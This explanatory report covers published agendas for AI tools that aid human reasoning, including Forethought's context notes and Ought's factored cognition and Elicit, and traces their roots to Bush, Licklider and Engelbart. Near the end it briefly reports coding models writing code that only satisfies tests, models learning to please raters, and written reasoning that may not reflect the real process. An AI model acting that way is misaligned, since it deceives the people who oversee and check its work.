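# Published Agendas and Design Sketches for AI Tools That Strengthen Human Reasoning

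## What these agendas are and who writes them

AI tools for human reasoning are programs that use AI models to help people check claims, forecast events, weigh decisions or settle disagreements. Since 2018 a few researchers and non-profit organisations, most of them worried about the dangers of advanced AI, have published plans for such tools, hoping that somebody would build them.

*Design Sketches* (2025), a set of proposals from the Oxford research non-profit Forethought, includes a mock-up of a web article that blames data centres for a water crisis. A small orange card beside the claim explains that agriculture, not a data centre, contaminated the water, and has buttons for getting more information and rating the note. The idea starts from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users attach context to a post and displays the note only if many readers across the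 political spectrum find it helpful. Forethought would like something similar to cover the whole web.

In Forethought's version, AI systems would write the notes. A classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) would predict which notes a broad range of readers would find helpful, so that a note could go live before readers rated it. Their ratings would then be used to check the predictions. Forethought guesses, very roughly, that a model would have to produce about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per tweet, which would cost about one to ten cents at late-2025 prices. That looks small for a post with thousands of readers. Forethought expects it to be harder to get platforms to adopt such notes and readers to trust the good ones and distrust the bad.

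### Agendas and design sketches

That proposal is a design sketch, a short description of a tool that does not exist yet. It covers what the user would see, how the tool might work inside, and where to start. The suggested first steps are usually much smaller than the full tool. For the context notes, Forethought suggests improving the bots that already write notes on X, looking for other platforms that want a similar system, and trying the method on images and video.

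An agenda is a published list or programme of tools its authors want built or research they want done. Examples include a collection of design sketches, a blog post with thirty project ideas, and an institute's programme of experiments.

Agendas are easy to confuse with research papers. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, published by Danny Halawi and colleagues in 2024, is a research paper. It reports on a system they built and tested, so readers can ask whether the results hold. An agenda has few results to check, but readers can ask whether the proposed tool would work, whether anyone would use it, and whether it would do good if they did.

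A product plan has an owner who intends to make the product and needs customers by some date. Forethought borrows some of that vocabulary, advising builders to look for "hair-on-fire" users (people whose need is urgent), but it has no product of its own in mind. In its newsletter post *AI tools for collective epistemics*, it calls the technologies "(overly-)specific". The detail is meant to help people imagine them, and Forethought expects that in some cases the most sensible versions will look quite different.

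The Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit that helps to start new organisations, issued a call for applications in 2025. Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on pilot projects, from 14 July to 3 October, with applications due by 9 June. Most agendas don't offer funding, so a reader who wants to pursue an idea has to find money elsewhere.

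### Four terms

*Epistemics* means how a person, group or society forms beliefs, and how accurate those beliefs tend to be. If the people in the town with the bad water all blame the data centre because of one confident article, and the hydrologist who knows better cannot reach them, the town's epistemics are poor, however clever its inhabitants are. *AI for epistemics* is the usual name for AI systems and tools meant to help people reach accurate and well-considered beliefs.

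*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AI able to do almost all the economically relevant work that people now do would qualify. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden wants society to prepare for AI with that ability.

*Differential technological development* means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that create it. For example, AI may one day make it easier to design a dangerous virus, but also easier to catch someone who tries to have one synthesised. A funder who pays now for a system to screen for such attempts can have it ready before the design tools spread, without stopping anyone's research. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up this kind of screening, among other applications.

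A *theory of change* is the series of steps by which a piece of work is supposed to produce the outcome its authors want. For the context notes, the steps are roughly that bots write accurate notes, platforms display them, readers come to trust them, public figures who mislead look bad, and so public figures mislead less. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from this last change in incentives, and comparatively little from individual readers learning that one article was wrong. Accurate notes would therefore achieve almost nothing if no platform displayed them.

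### Why people worried about AI write them

The motive for these agendas starts from a forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), in which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. According to the summary in Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, such a period would bring consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. Governments and companies would have much less time than institutions normally take to decide matters such as how to control new weapons or how far to trust an AI system with power.

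In *Project ideas*, Finnveden notes that very few people want AI to seize power by force, so he thinks most of the danger comes from somebody mistakenly underestimating a real risk. He later called such mistakes "unforced errors" and estimated that his probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. He reasons about human extinction in the same way.

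That is a subjective probability, and it depends on the assumption that powerful people would mostly act well if they saw clearly, which they might not. Two rival companies could both understand that a race is dangerous and still race because neither trusts the other to stop, and better forecasts would then help little. Forethought's 2025 essay allows for this problem by including tools for negotiating agreements and verifying treaties alongside those for forecasting and fact-checking, and it warns that better coordination could also help a small clique gain and keep power.

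Finnveden and Forethought both argue for working on these tools now, even though AI models are improving anyway and will presumably become better advisers without special effort. Finnveden argues that nobody knows whether AI will be able to analyse a problem such as destructive new technology before or after it has the capabilities that cause the problem, so it seems worth speeding up the analysis. Forethought expects the market to supply most valuable applications eventually but to leave gaps, and adds that when capabilities change quickly, even a lead of a few months could mean the protective tool arrives first. It also notes that one team can usually build a helpful tool without asking anyone, whereas delaying a harmful one may need wide agreement.

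Some readers doubt that tools like these would improve public judgement. Ben Goldhaber and Oly Sourbut of the Future of Life Foundation wrote an essay about infrastructure for tracing claims to their origins. Under the forum version, *A full epistemic stack*, one commenter objected that a lot of capital is invested in influencing opinion, and that over the last decade, projects that looked as if they were about better epistemic norms had usually been captured for a political agenda. This objection is harder to answer than the one about cost, because a context layer would be more worth capturing if it worked well and reached everyone.

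### The documents, 2018 to 2026

The main documents, in order of appearance:

- March 2018: Ought, a new non-profit, publishes a technical review of *factored cognition*, which means breaking a hard question into small pieces for workers who do not see the whole. The review ends with a plan for experiments. By July, according to Ought's *Progress update* (2018) of that month, the group has released two open-source prototypes, Mosaic and Patchwork.
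- April 2022: Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, and a co-author post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which GreaterWrong's *Ought* page lists along with the group's earlier posts.
- Early 2020s: the Collective Intelligence Project and the AI Objectives Institute set out their programmes for collective decisions about technology.
- 3 January 2024: Finnveden publishes a series of project lists for people who expect transformative AI within about ten years. One list is about epistemics.
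- 23 August 2024: Finnveden returns to the subject with a longer argument about which projects in AI for epistemics would last.
- 14 March 2025: Forethought makes its general case for building protective AI applications early.
- Late 2025: Goldhaber and Sourbut publish their essay on the epistemic stack.
- 25 December 2025: Forethought publishes its sketches for collective epistemics, including the context notes.
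- 5 February 2026: Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) gathers the whole series, nineteen tools in five clusters.

### Who publishes them, and who pays

Ought's stated mission, in its *Progress update* (December 2018), was to work out how machine learning could support tasks that require thinking and reflection. Stuhlmüller had been a researcher at Stanford. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $525,000 for Ought's general support, and its technical adviser Paul Christiano made a further grant. The two grants were meant to let Ought hire up to three people. Ought later spun out a company that makes the research assistant Elicit.

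Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on ways for the public to take part in governing new technology. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley started the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research group.

Finnveden wrote his lists as an individual and published them on his own blog. They also appear on Forethought's *Lukas Finnveden* page, which describes him as a research fellow at Open Philanthropy and, before that, a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

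Forethought began work in mid-2024. Its launch post, *Forethought a new AI macrostrategy group*, described its backers only as two high-net-worth donors, and its *About us* page still lists private individuals as its source of funding. Forethought does research and leaves building tools to others. It sought $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), where the research topics for 2026 included the character of AI systems, the risk of a small group using AI to stage a coup, and the governance of space, but not the tools from the sketches.

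The Future of Life Foundation says its main work is identifying which new organisations could do most to make technology safe and beneficial, and getting people to found them. Of all these bodies, it comes closest to having a way to turn a list of ideas into a working team. Goldhaber and Sourbut wrote their essay in a personal capacity, though they say their work at the foundation informs it.

These people know one another. Forethought thanks Stuhlmüller, Finnveden, Goldhaber and Owain Evans for their input to the sketches. Goldhaber and Evans wrote up an experiment in relay problem-solving in 2020, in a post that GreaterWrong files under Ought. Open Philanthropy funded Ought and employed Finnveden; under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it recommends Forethought to donors. So the same tool appearing on three lists is weaker evidence of its merit than it would be if three strangers had proposed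 it independently.

### Did anyone build the tools because of the lists?

The rest of this report covers two questions about each proposal. The first is what happened to it after publication, which can be answered from the record. The result, called *uptake* here, may be nothing, a prototype, a tool that somebody maintains, or a tool that outsiders use. The second is whether the list that included the proposal affected that outcome, which is much harder to establish.

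Often the tool came before the proposal. Bots were writing notes on X some months before Forethought proposed extending the idea to the rest of the web, and Forethought mentions that early prototypes already existed of another tool it sketched, a widget that rates public figures on their past statements. Builders may also have had the same ideas independently, since better language models made many of these tools look feasible to many people at once. The people who write these agendas do not assume success. In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* (the same essay under its other title), Goldhaber and Sourbut refer to a long list of premature and overambitious projects in this area that achieved very few of their aims, and they suspect that distribution and uptake are the biggest challenge.

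The 2025 fellowship shows how hard it can be to trace what led to a project. A reply to a reader on Forethought's newsletter reports that people are continuing several of that year's projects, in several cases with the foundation's support. The fellows started in July 2025, five months before the first sketches came out, so they cannot have got the idea from the published sketches. They could have got it from Finnveden's lists, Forethought's March essay, or a conversation with any of the people involved in both.

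## The tradition of augmenting human intelligence

The ideas behind most of the tools on these lists are much older than language models. They belong to a tradition of *intelligence augmentation*, which uses machines to help people think better rather than to think for them. Its founding texts appeared between 1945 and 1962, when the machines were microfilm readers and room-sized computers.

### Bush's memex

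In *As We May Think*, Vannevar Bush (1945) proposed that the scientists whose work he had coordinated during the Second World War turn to making the record of human knowledge usable. Research was piling up faster than specialists could read it. Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity had gone unnoticed for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people able to extend it, and Bush thought similar losses must still be happening.

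Bush criticized the way libraries file things. A catalogue puts each item in one place, under a letter or number, and a reader who has found one item has to start again to find the next. He observed that the mind works by association and moves straight from one item to another.

Bush's remedy was the memex, a desk with translucent screens on top and the owner's books, letters and notes inside on microfilm. To link two items, the owner would project them side by side and press a key. The machine would then mark each item with dots encoding the other's index number. A photocell could read the dots, so whenever one item was in view, pressing a button would bring up the other. A series of such links formed a trail. Bush imagined an owner who wonders why the short Turkish bow seemed to outdo the English longbow in the Crusades. He links an encyclopaedia article to a passage in a history book,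 branches off into textbooks on elasticity, and adds a page of his own analysis. Years later, when he and a friend are discussing how people resist innovations, he calls up the trail, photographs it and gives the friend a copy for his own memex.

Bush expected some people to build trails professionally, and he expected a scholar's pupils to inherit the steps of his reasoning along with his conclusions. The Future of Life Foundation's epistemic stack would similarly let readers trace a claim back to its evidence. But a trail contains only what its maker thought relevant. Someone with a bad theory of the longbow could build a long, well-made trail supporting it, and the memex had no way to detect the error.

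Vannevar Bush had an economic explanation for why machines for advanced analysis were late. Leibniz's calculating machine never came into wide use because building it took more labour than it would have saved. By 1945 adding machines were common because businesses bought them, while machines for advanced analysis had hardly any buyers. Forethought raises a similar concern about gaps in the market for protective tools.

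### Licklider's log

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider asked which parts of mental work a machine could take over. He could find no time-and-motion study of a scientist thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he logged his own working hours. Keeping records soon became his main activity, and he gave up the detailed version. He estimated that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think.

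J.C.R. Licklider once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. Making the results comparable took him several hours, after which he saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose which problems to attempt largely by how much clerical work they would take.

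Licklider's diary of his own work over one summer cannot support a general figure, and he hoped, without much confidence, that he was untypical. His speech example is more persuasive than the percentage, because anyone who has merged data from several sources will recognise the problem.

Licklider concluded that people and computers should divide the work. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test these against data, run simulations and plot graphs. They would help people who were still working out what the problem was, and do so fast enough for the results to be useful. With the methods of 1960, he pointed out, a commander who formulated a problem one day would spend the next day with a programmer and receive a twenty-foot sheet of numbers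 the following week, after the battle was over.

Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably do most thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that it would be 1980 before they could do much of military significance by themselves, which he reckoned left five years to develop the human-computer partnership and fifteen to use it. He added that the fifteen might be ten or 500, and the interim did turn out much longer than fifteen years. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, reads him as saying that augmentation may be a passing phase on the way to full automation, but one long enough to be worth planning for. Karpathy also notes that the signs of rapid progress Licklider cited did not hold up.

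### Engelbart's system

Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), written at the Stanford Research Institute for the Air Force, started from the claim that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or output, and that people had less and less time to solve them. Engelbart saw machines as belonging to one of four means by which a culture extends what an individual can do. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers, for handling things or symbols. Language is the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols attached to them. Methodology is the procedures and strategies a person uses to organise work towards a goal. Training makes the person skilled enough with the other three for them to be useful.

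Engelbart called the combination of a human with language, artifacts, methodology and training the H-LAM/T system. On this view, when a person works out a hard problem on paper, the person, notation, pencil and learned method together show more intelligence than the person could alone, though the person has not become cleverer. The designer's job is to improve the combination.

Engelbart used an imaginary writing machine to explain why the parts have to change together. The machine had a stylus that could copy any line of earlier typing, which would save some retyping. It would also let a writer put down a first draft in any order and rearrange it afterwards. With drafts so easy to revise, it would become practical to keep elaborate working files, and those would allow more complicated ways of planning. A small change in the artifact would therefore change the method, and the writer would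 need new habits to benefit from it.

He therefore proposed a research strategy of pursuing the quickest gains first and using the added effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He recommended starting with a system to help computer programmers, who could then build its successors faster. In *Boosting our Collective IQ* (1995), Engelbart called this strategy "bootstrapping" and described the mouse, on-screen windows and shared-screen conferencing as by-products of the larger framework. Bush influenced him directly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review*, a blog essay on the history of hypertext, Engelbart quoted the memex article at length and went on to found a laboratory that would, in essence, build a version of the machine.

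Engelbart compared the gains he hoped for with the gains in travel since the days of horses and sailing boats, but he had no measurements to support this. He thought no existing theory could evaluate the whole system, so it would have to be tested by experiment. That experiment never fully happened, because the mouse and windows reached almost everyone but the new methods and training he thought equally necessary mostly did not.

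### Criticism beside the claim

Bush's trails were private until their owner shared them. K. Eric Drexler, better known for his ideas about nanotechnology, wanted public links. In his 1987 essay *Hypertext Publishing and the Evolution of Knowledge*, he observed that a printed refutation comes out months after the original, often in another journal, and many people who read the original never see it. He proposed a system in which anyone could publish a comment and attach it to the exact sentence it concerned. The link would run both ways, so a reader of the original would find the criticism there. Since anyone could comment, readers would need filters to hide the junk.

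Drexler based the case on an analogy with evolution. People put forward ideas and criticism weeds out the bad ones, so quicker and better-aimed criticism should leave better ideas. Tom Breeden, who reviewed the essay, thought such a system would help most with questions like acid rain or nuclear winter, where experts from several disciplines must understand one another. He added that nobody had yet built it. Miller (1994) made a companion argument about whole societies in *The Open Society and Its Media*. He held that a society's knowledge evolves in its media, and he credited open media and open markets for much of the difference between free and Marxist societies.

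Links on the World Wide Web ran in only one direction, so a page's readers could not tell who had criticised it. Several people tried to fix this. In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson proposed a "backlinks" button for browsers, which would send the page's address to a search engine that could list the pages citing it. Ideally, the browser would then jump to the place in the citing page where the link stood. A version ran in Netscape 2.0, but Netscape 3.0 disabled the feature it needed. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with nanotechnology and other fast-moving technologies, had a wider project to let people annotate documents in threads and add links to pages they did not own. One of its staff presented the project at an event of Engelbart's Bootstrap Institute.

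CritLink, a tool from the same period for commenting on other people's web pages, worked but kept too few users, according to *Some links* (2006), a list of readings on a blog about hypertext. Readers probably had no reason to install it until there were plenty of comments, and critics had no reason to write comments until there were readers. Forethought's context notes return to Drexler's idea of showing criticism beside the claim, but AI systems write the criticism, so there is no need to recruit critics first. Readers still have to see the notes, and publishers have little incentive to display objections to their own articles.

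### New ways to think, or answers

By 2017, machine learning had revived the question of what a computer should give its user. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen (2017) contrasted what they called cognitive outsourcing, in which a person hands over a problem and receives a solution, with cognitive transformation. In the latter, the computer gives people new operations that they can learn to think with, as earlier generations learned to think with maps and Arabic numerals.

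Carter and Nielsen's main example was a tool for designing typefaces. A neural network trained on many thousands of fonts learns to represent each one as a list of numbers. Subtracting the average list for the other fonts from the average for the bold fonts gives a direction, and a slider that moves a new font in that direction makes it bolder. This works better than thickening every stroke because the network has learned regularities in how designers embolden letters, such as keeping the gap inside an "A" open. A user who plays with the slider can start to see those regularities too. Carter and Nielsen also noted that a model trained on existing designs steers users towards what already looks normal, although the most original work often doesn't look normal.

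They offered the tool as a demonstration and didn't test whether people who used it became better designers. This gap is common in the tradition, because it is much harder to measure whether someone has acquired a new way of thinking than to measure how often an answer is right.

### Which thinking to speed up

Engelbart assumed that better problem-solving was good for everyone. Researchers worried about AI had reason to doubt this, since it would also help people building dangerous systems. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) called their answer *differential intellectual progress*, which means prioritising intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. Applied to AI, it means that knowledge of how to make superhuman systems safe should advance faster than knowledge of how to build them. The idea is close to differential technological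 development but also covers philosophy and mathematics.

Suppose powerful AI needs ten more years of research and the knowledge to make it safe needs twelve. A tool that doubles everybody's research speed cuts these to five and six years, so the dangerous system still comes first. To prevent this, the tool has to either speed up safety research over 20% more than it speeds up AI development, or change somebody's mind about building the system before it can be made safe. Finnveden's argument about unforced errors relies mainly on the second route.

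Writers also disagreed over timing. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge suggested in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people linked to computers and networks might reach superhuman ability more easily than a machine could alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), thought it would be harder to improve a brain than to build a mind from scratch. He compared improving a brain to enlarging a living bird in steps, without killing it, until it was as big and as fast as a Boeing 747. The comparison is a good argument against relying on surgery or drugs, but a weaker one against software, which leaves the brain unchanged. Such software is, however, limited by how fast a person can read.

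### Cyborgism

In February 2023, Nicholas Kees and a pseudonymous co-author, Janus, brought the two lines of thought together in *Cyborgism*, a proposal for AI safety research. They worried that the obvious plan, training language models into autonomous research assistants, would produce the goal-directed systems that safety researchers feared. They preferred to leave the model as a predictor of text and let a person supply the goals.

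Janus had already made a tool for working this way, Loom, which displays a text as a branching tree. From any point the model produces several continuations, and the user picks one, edits it, or goes back and tries another branch. The model contributes variety and recall, and the user decides at every fork where the text goes. Learning to steer a raw model well takes a lot of practice, so this is one of the few recent proposals that, like Engelbart's, take training seriously.

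The evidence for Kees and Janus's approach was mostly the experience of a few skilled users. Kees and Janus also admitted that the same skills could speed up work on making AI more powerful, and hoped to limit this by directing the methods at safety researchers. AI developers outside that small group instead put most of their effort into assistants, and later into agents that carry out long tasks alone.

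### People in the loop

The main objection to the whole tradition is that the person becomes the slow part and gets removed. Going by Licklider's log, if a machine instantly did the 85 per cent of his work that didn't need a person, a forty-hour week would shrink to roughly six hours, a gain of nearly seven times. Improving the machine further couldn't shorten those six hours, but a system without a person wouldn't have that limit. Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, added that systems which act also learn from the results, so he expected them to overtake purely advisory ones in ability as well as speed.

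In a 2005 online chess tournament that allowed any mixture of people and programs, two American amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov credited the amateurs' method of working with the programs, as Engelbart would have. By most accounts, chess programs later became so strong that a human partner added little or nothing.

Experiments on other tasks suggest the same. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when the person was stronger alone, and to do worse when the AI was. Most of the experiments used short decision tasks, and the results were better when the task was to create something. These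 findings are discouraging for arrangements in which a person must approve the conclusions of a more capable system.

Defenders can answer that the interim may be long enough. Licklider's reply has held up so far, but it depends on a forecast, and it gets weaker as AI systems do more on their own. But if tools help people make a few important decisions well during the interim, they will have been worth building even if they are obsolete soon after.

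Another answer is to have people check only the doubtful or consequential steps of a machine's work, which may avoid the delay of reading every line. Ought's plan to break reasoning into pieces that people can inspect is an example of this approach. The approach needs a reliable way to find the steps worth checking, and it would fail if a system made errors without any sign of doubt.

For this report's subject, the strongest reply seems to be about authority. A chess engine's human partner is there to win games and has no purpose once he stops helping. But a voter, a judge or a minister is there because the decision belongs to them, and replacing them with something faster would change who governs. For such people, whether a tool leaves them better informed matters more than whether a fully automatic system would be faster. Still, a government that expects its rival to let machines decide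 within minutes will be tempted to do the same, and then the reply holds only if both sides agree to keep people in charge.

### What the later agendas kept

The later lists keep one part of Licklider's division of labour, that people set the goals. They also keep Drexler's idea of putting criticism beside the claim, and Engelbart's rule of taking early gains and building on them. Engelbart's rule reappears in Forethought's case for getting protective tools a few months sooner.

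The design sketches mostly leave out training. Engelbart designed for professionals prepared to relearn how to work, and Kees and Janus wanted people to practice at length with a raw model. A context note, by contrast, has to help someone who glances at it for five seconds. Requiring little training makes wide use more likely, but it gives up the deeper changes in method that Engelbart expected to bring the largest gains.

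The later agendas also drop the assumption that judgement stays with the person. Bush wrote that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute", and Licklider gave computers only a secondary part in deciding what was relevant. Forethought's context notes would leave most of that work to models. Bush's user could see every link in a trail because he had made them all. The reader of an AI-written note has to trust the system's selection of evidence unless somebody tests the system against *ground truth*, an independent answer to check its output against. Such answers are easy to get for facts like a bridge's length, but scarce for the disputed questions people most want help with.

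## Ought's plan to scale up reasoning, and the research assistant Elicit

Ought started from questions whose answers can't easily be checked against a known correct one. *What we do and why* (2019) gives as examples which policies would curb climate change and what career a person should choose. Machine learning in 2019 did well only on tasks with a clear score or quick feedback, and nobody can score a climate policy for decades. Ought hoped to answer such questions through factored cognition, in which people, and later machines, each handle a piece small enough for somebody to check. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a tutorial for programmers, adds that the pieces should be "mostly independent" of one another.

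Working this way is slow and awkward, but Paul Christiano's research on AI safety gave a reason to do it. It is easy to collect thousands of examples of what people do with ten minutes of thought and train a model to imitate them, but impossible to collect that many examples of ten years' thought. But if enough ten-minute pieces add up to ten years' worth, many copies of a model that only imitates careful people could together answer questions beyond any one person, without anyone having to train a model to reach a distant goal by whatever means worked. The plan fails if the pieces don't add up, so Ought tested that first.

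### One question, split into pieces

Suppose a paper reports a trial in which some patients received a vitamin drip and others a drip of sugar water. A reviewer wants to know whether the trial used a placebo (a sham treatment that patients can't tell from the real one) and what it was. A program that Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, built at Ought splits the question roughly like this:

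- Did the trial use a placebo?
  - Judging by the groups of patients, was there one?
    - What groups did the trial have?
      - Which of these two paragraphs tells more about the groups? (The program asks this about many pairs.)
      - Given the best paragraphs, what were the groups?
    - What did each group receive?
    - Does any group look like a placebo group, and could its patients tell?
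  - Judging by each paragraph on its own, was there one?
- If so, what was it?

At the lowest level, the model compares two paragraphs, using instructions that don't mention a placebo. The program then passes the answers back up. It uses the best paragraphs to identify two groups, one of which received sugar water. If the patients couldn't tell the drips apart, this branch returns "yes". The other branch counts what the individual paragraphs indicate, and the program combines the two branches' answers. To describe the placebo, it ranks the paragraphs again and answers from the best ones.

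If the final answer is wrong, a programmer can open the record and see whether the model picked the wrong paragraph or misread the right one.

### Experiments with people

No model in 2018 could do the pieces of a divided task well, so Ought used people instead. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten participants, from OpenAI and similar organisations, worked mainly on reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. In most sessions, a participant had 90 seconds with each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time. It also thought the time limit made participants frantic, and came to prefer limiting how many characters each could read.

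In a separate experiment, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay, each spending ten minutes before leaving notes for the next. Ought counted 98 sign-ups and about 47 hours of work. The players solved four of the 40 puzzles. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one puzzle in turn, and one wrong line of code was still there at the end. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, so not all the failures are evidence against splitting up the work.

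In March 2019 Ought switched from dividing up the work of answering a question to dividing up the work of judging answers, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a finished Sudoku. In its experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one was honest while the other tried to pass off a wrong answer. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Whenever their answers to a question differed, a new judge with the same limits had to decide who was right, and this continued until a judge could choose without asking anything. One such tree of questions was still unfinished after more than two months, though 22 people had worked through 195 assignments. Ought had hoped that participants would discover good questioning strategies as they played, but concluded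 that a few people would have to design them.

Ought (2020) then simplified the set-up and got its clearest results. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that undercut the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and a claim passed only if every step did. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. With the best settings, judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and two other settings it reported gave 59% and 55%. Accuracy was not clearly higher for arguments with a layer of subclaims than for arguments without one (69% against 65%), although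 the approach depends on gains from splitting arguments further.

One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit the claim. Anyone who read the whole review would have realised that the critic meant immature adults, but no single 200-character quotation showed this.

Finer splitting might not help with such cases, because the evidence is spread over the whole text. It also creates more chances to reject a sound argument. If judges accept a sound step 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they accept a sound four-step argument about 66% of the time and a sound twenty-step argument about 12% of the time. Having several people judge each step reduces errors only if they don't all make the same mistake. In the film experiment, most judges who accepted a false claim had overlooked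 the same kind of gap in the evidence.

Defenders of the approach had always expected that matching an expert would take very large trees, with software handling most of the branches, rather than small groups of people. That is a reasonable reply, but it means no experiment Ought could afford with human participants was likely to refute the idea.

### Language models take over the pieces

In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, to split questions into steps on its own. To work out how many cells a tiny frog has, for example, the system was supposed to divide the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. Its steps matched a person's 15% of the time. A similar system correctly answered about 30% of a set of questions that needed several web searches. *Factored Cognition*, by the independent research group EleutherAI, later used splitting to help GPT-3 solve arithmetic problems that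 it otherwise got wrong.

By 2023 language models were good enough to work with real papers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues started from the method then running in Elicit, which picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and had a model answer from it. Splitting the task into more parts raised correct descriptions of the placebo from 5 in 20 to 13 in 20, and accuracy in deciding whether there was a placebo from 71% to 98%. Almost all of the gain in accuracy on the second task came from asking about each paragraph separately. The part of the method that reasoned about groups of patients, as an expert would, added almost nothing, and a simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%.

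Keywords were much less useful for finding how well patients stuck to their treatment, since papers describe this in many different ways. The old method scored 53% on this question, and most of its errors came from picking the wrong paragraph. The team then had the model estimate, for each paragraph, how likely it would be to reply that the answer was not mentioned, and kept the paragraphs where that reply was improbable. Together with a few worked examples from experts, this raised the score to 70%. The same method raised accuracy on 100 questions about language-processing papers from 38% to 69%.

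These are solid gains on small test sets, but Reppert and colleagues attribute most of them to helping the model cope with long texts. That benefit has shrunk because later models can read a whole paper at once. Splitting texts into parts has come back for much longer inputs. Slides in Stanford's *Recursive LM* (2026) describe models that call themselves on parts of a text and handle up to ten million tokens, at a cost comparable to other methods. The purpose there is to handle longer inputs, though, and nobody has to read the intermediate steps.

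### Supervising how an answer is reached

In April 2022 Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, who ran Ought's operations, argued for building AI systems from steps that people understand and checking each step, which they called supervising process. They preferred this to adjusting a system until its final results score well, which they called supervising outcomes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the parts and the plan, though nobody had seen it happen. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought people should be able to trust a literature review for the same reason. Someone wondering whether to take iron supplements would list the relevant studies, check whether each was a randomised trial with little bias and had patients similar to them, drop the bad ones and only then draw a conclusion.

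They saw two advantages over outcome training. Long-range forecasts and policy decisions yield no outcomes to train on for years, so outcome training would mainly improve skills with quick feedback, such as persuading people or keeping them watching videos. For a powerful system judged on a score, corrupting the score might also be easier than doing the work. They worried that outcome training would be hard to reverse, because a developer can nearly always improve a given score by training all the parts together, and the parts then lose their separate meanings. One reader asked why a company under competitive pressure would keep the parts separate, and another doubted that a hand-built system with thousands of steps would be easier to debug than a trained one.

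Reppert and colleagues predicted in 2023 that, without better infrastructure, outcome training would "eventually crush" the alternative on performance. This more or less happened. From late 2024, OpenAI, DeepSeek and others made large gains by rewarding models for correct final answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's Deep Research, released in early 2025 and trained end to end, finds sources and writes cited reports. It does much the same job as the iron-supplement procedure, but no one has to specify or approve the steps.

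The warning about corrupted scores has held up better. Developers have caught coding models writing code that only satisfies the tests. It is harder to tell whether an end-to-end literature review is sound, so Ought's worry still applies there. A system that learns to please raters may produce work that looks systematic but is worse in ways the raters can't easily measure.

Newer models write out reasoning before they answer, but the written steps may not be what produced the answer, so supervising them may not mean supervising the real process. Reppert and colleagues pointed out that the answer is sure to depend on the written steps only when a separate model call has to answer from those steps alone. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model Generated Reasoning* reports that a model's stated reasoning was more faithful when it answered each subquestion in a fresh context,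 where it had less chance to use misleading cues in the original question without saying so. Faithfulness is probably the best surviving argument for factored cognition, and it holds even if splitting up questions doesn't make the answers more accurate.

### Elicit

Ought tried to put this into practice with its product Elicit. A user enters a research question, and Elicit searches for papers by meaning as well as by wording. It then fills in a table with one row per paper and one column per thing the user wants to know, such as who the patients were or what dose they took. It can also show the passage an entry is based on.

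In 2023, Ought spun Elicit out into a public benefit corporation, which can take investment and sell subscriptions but has a charter that also commits it to a public purpose.

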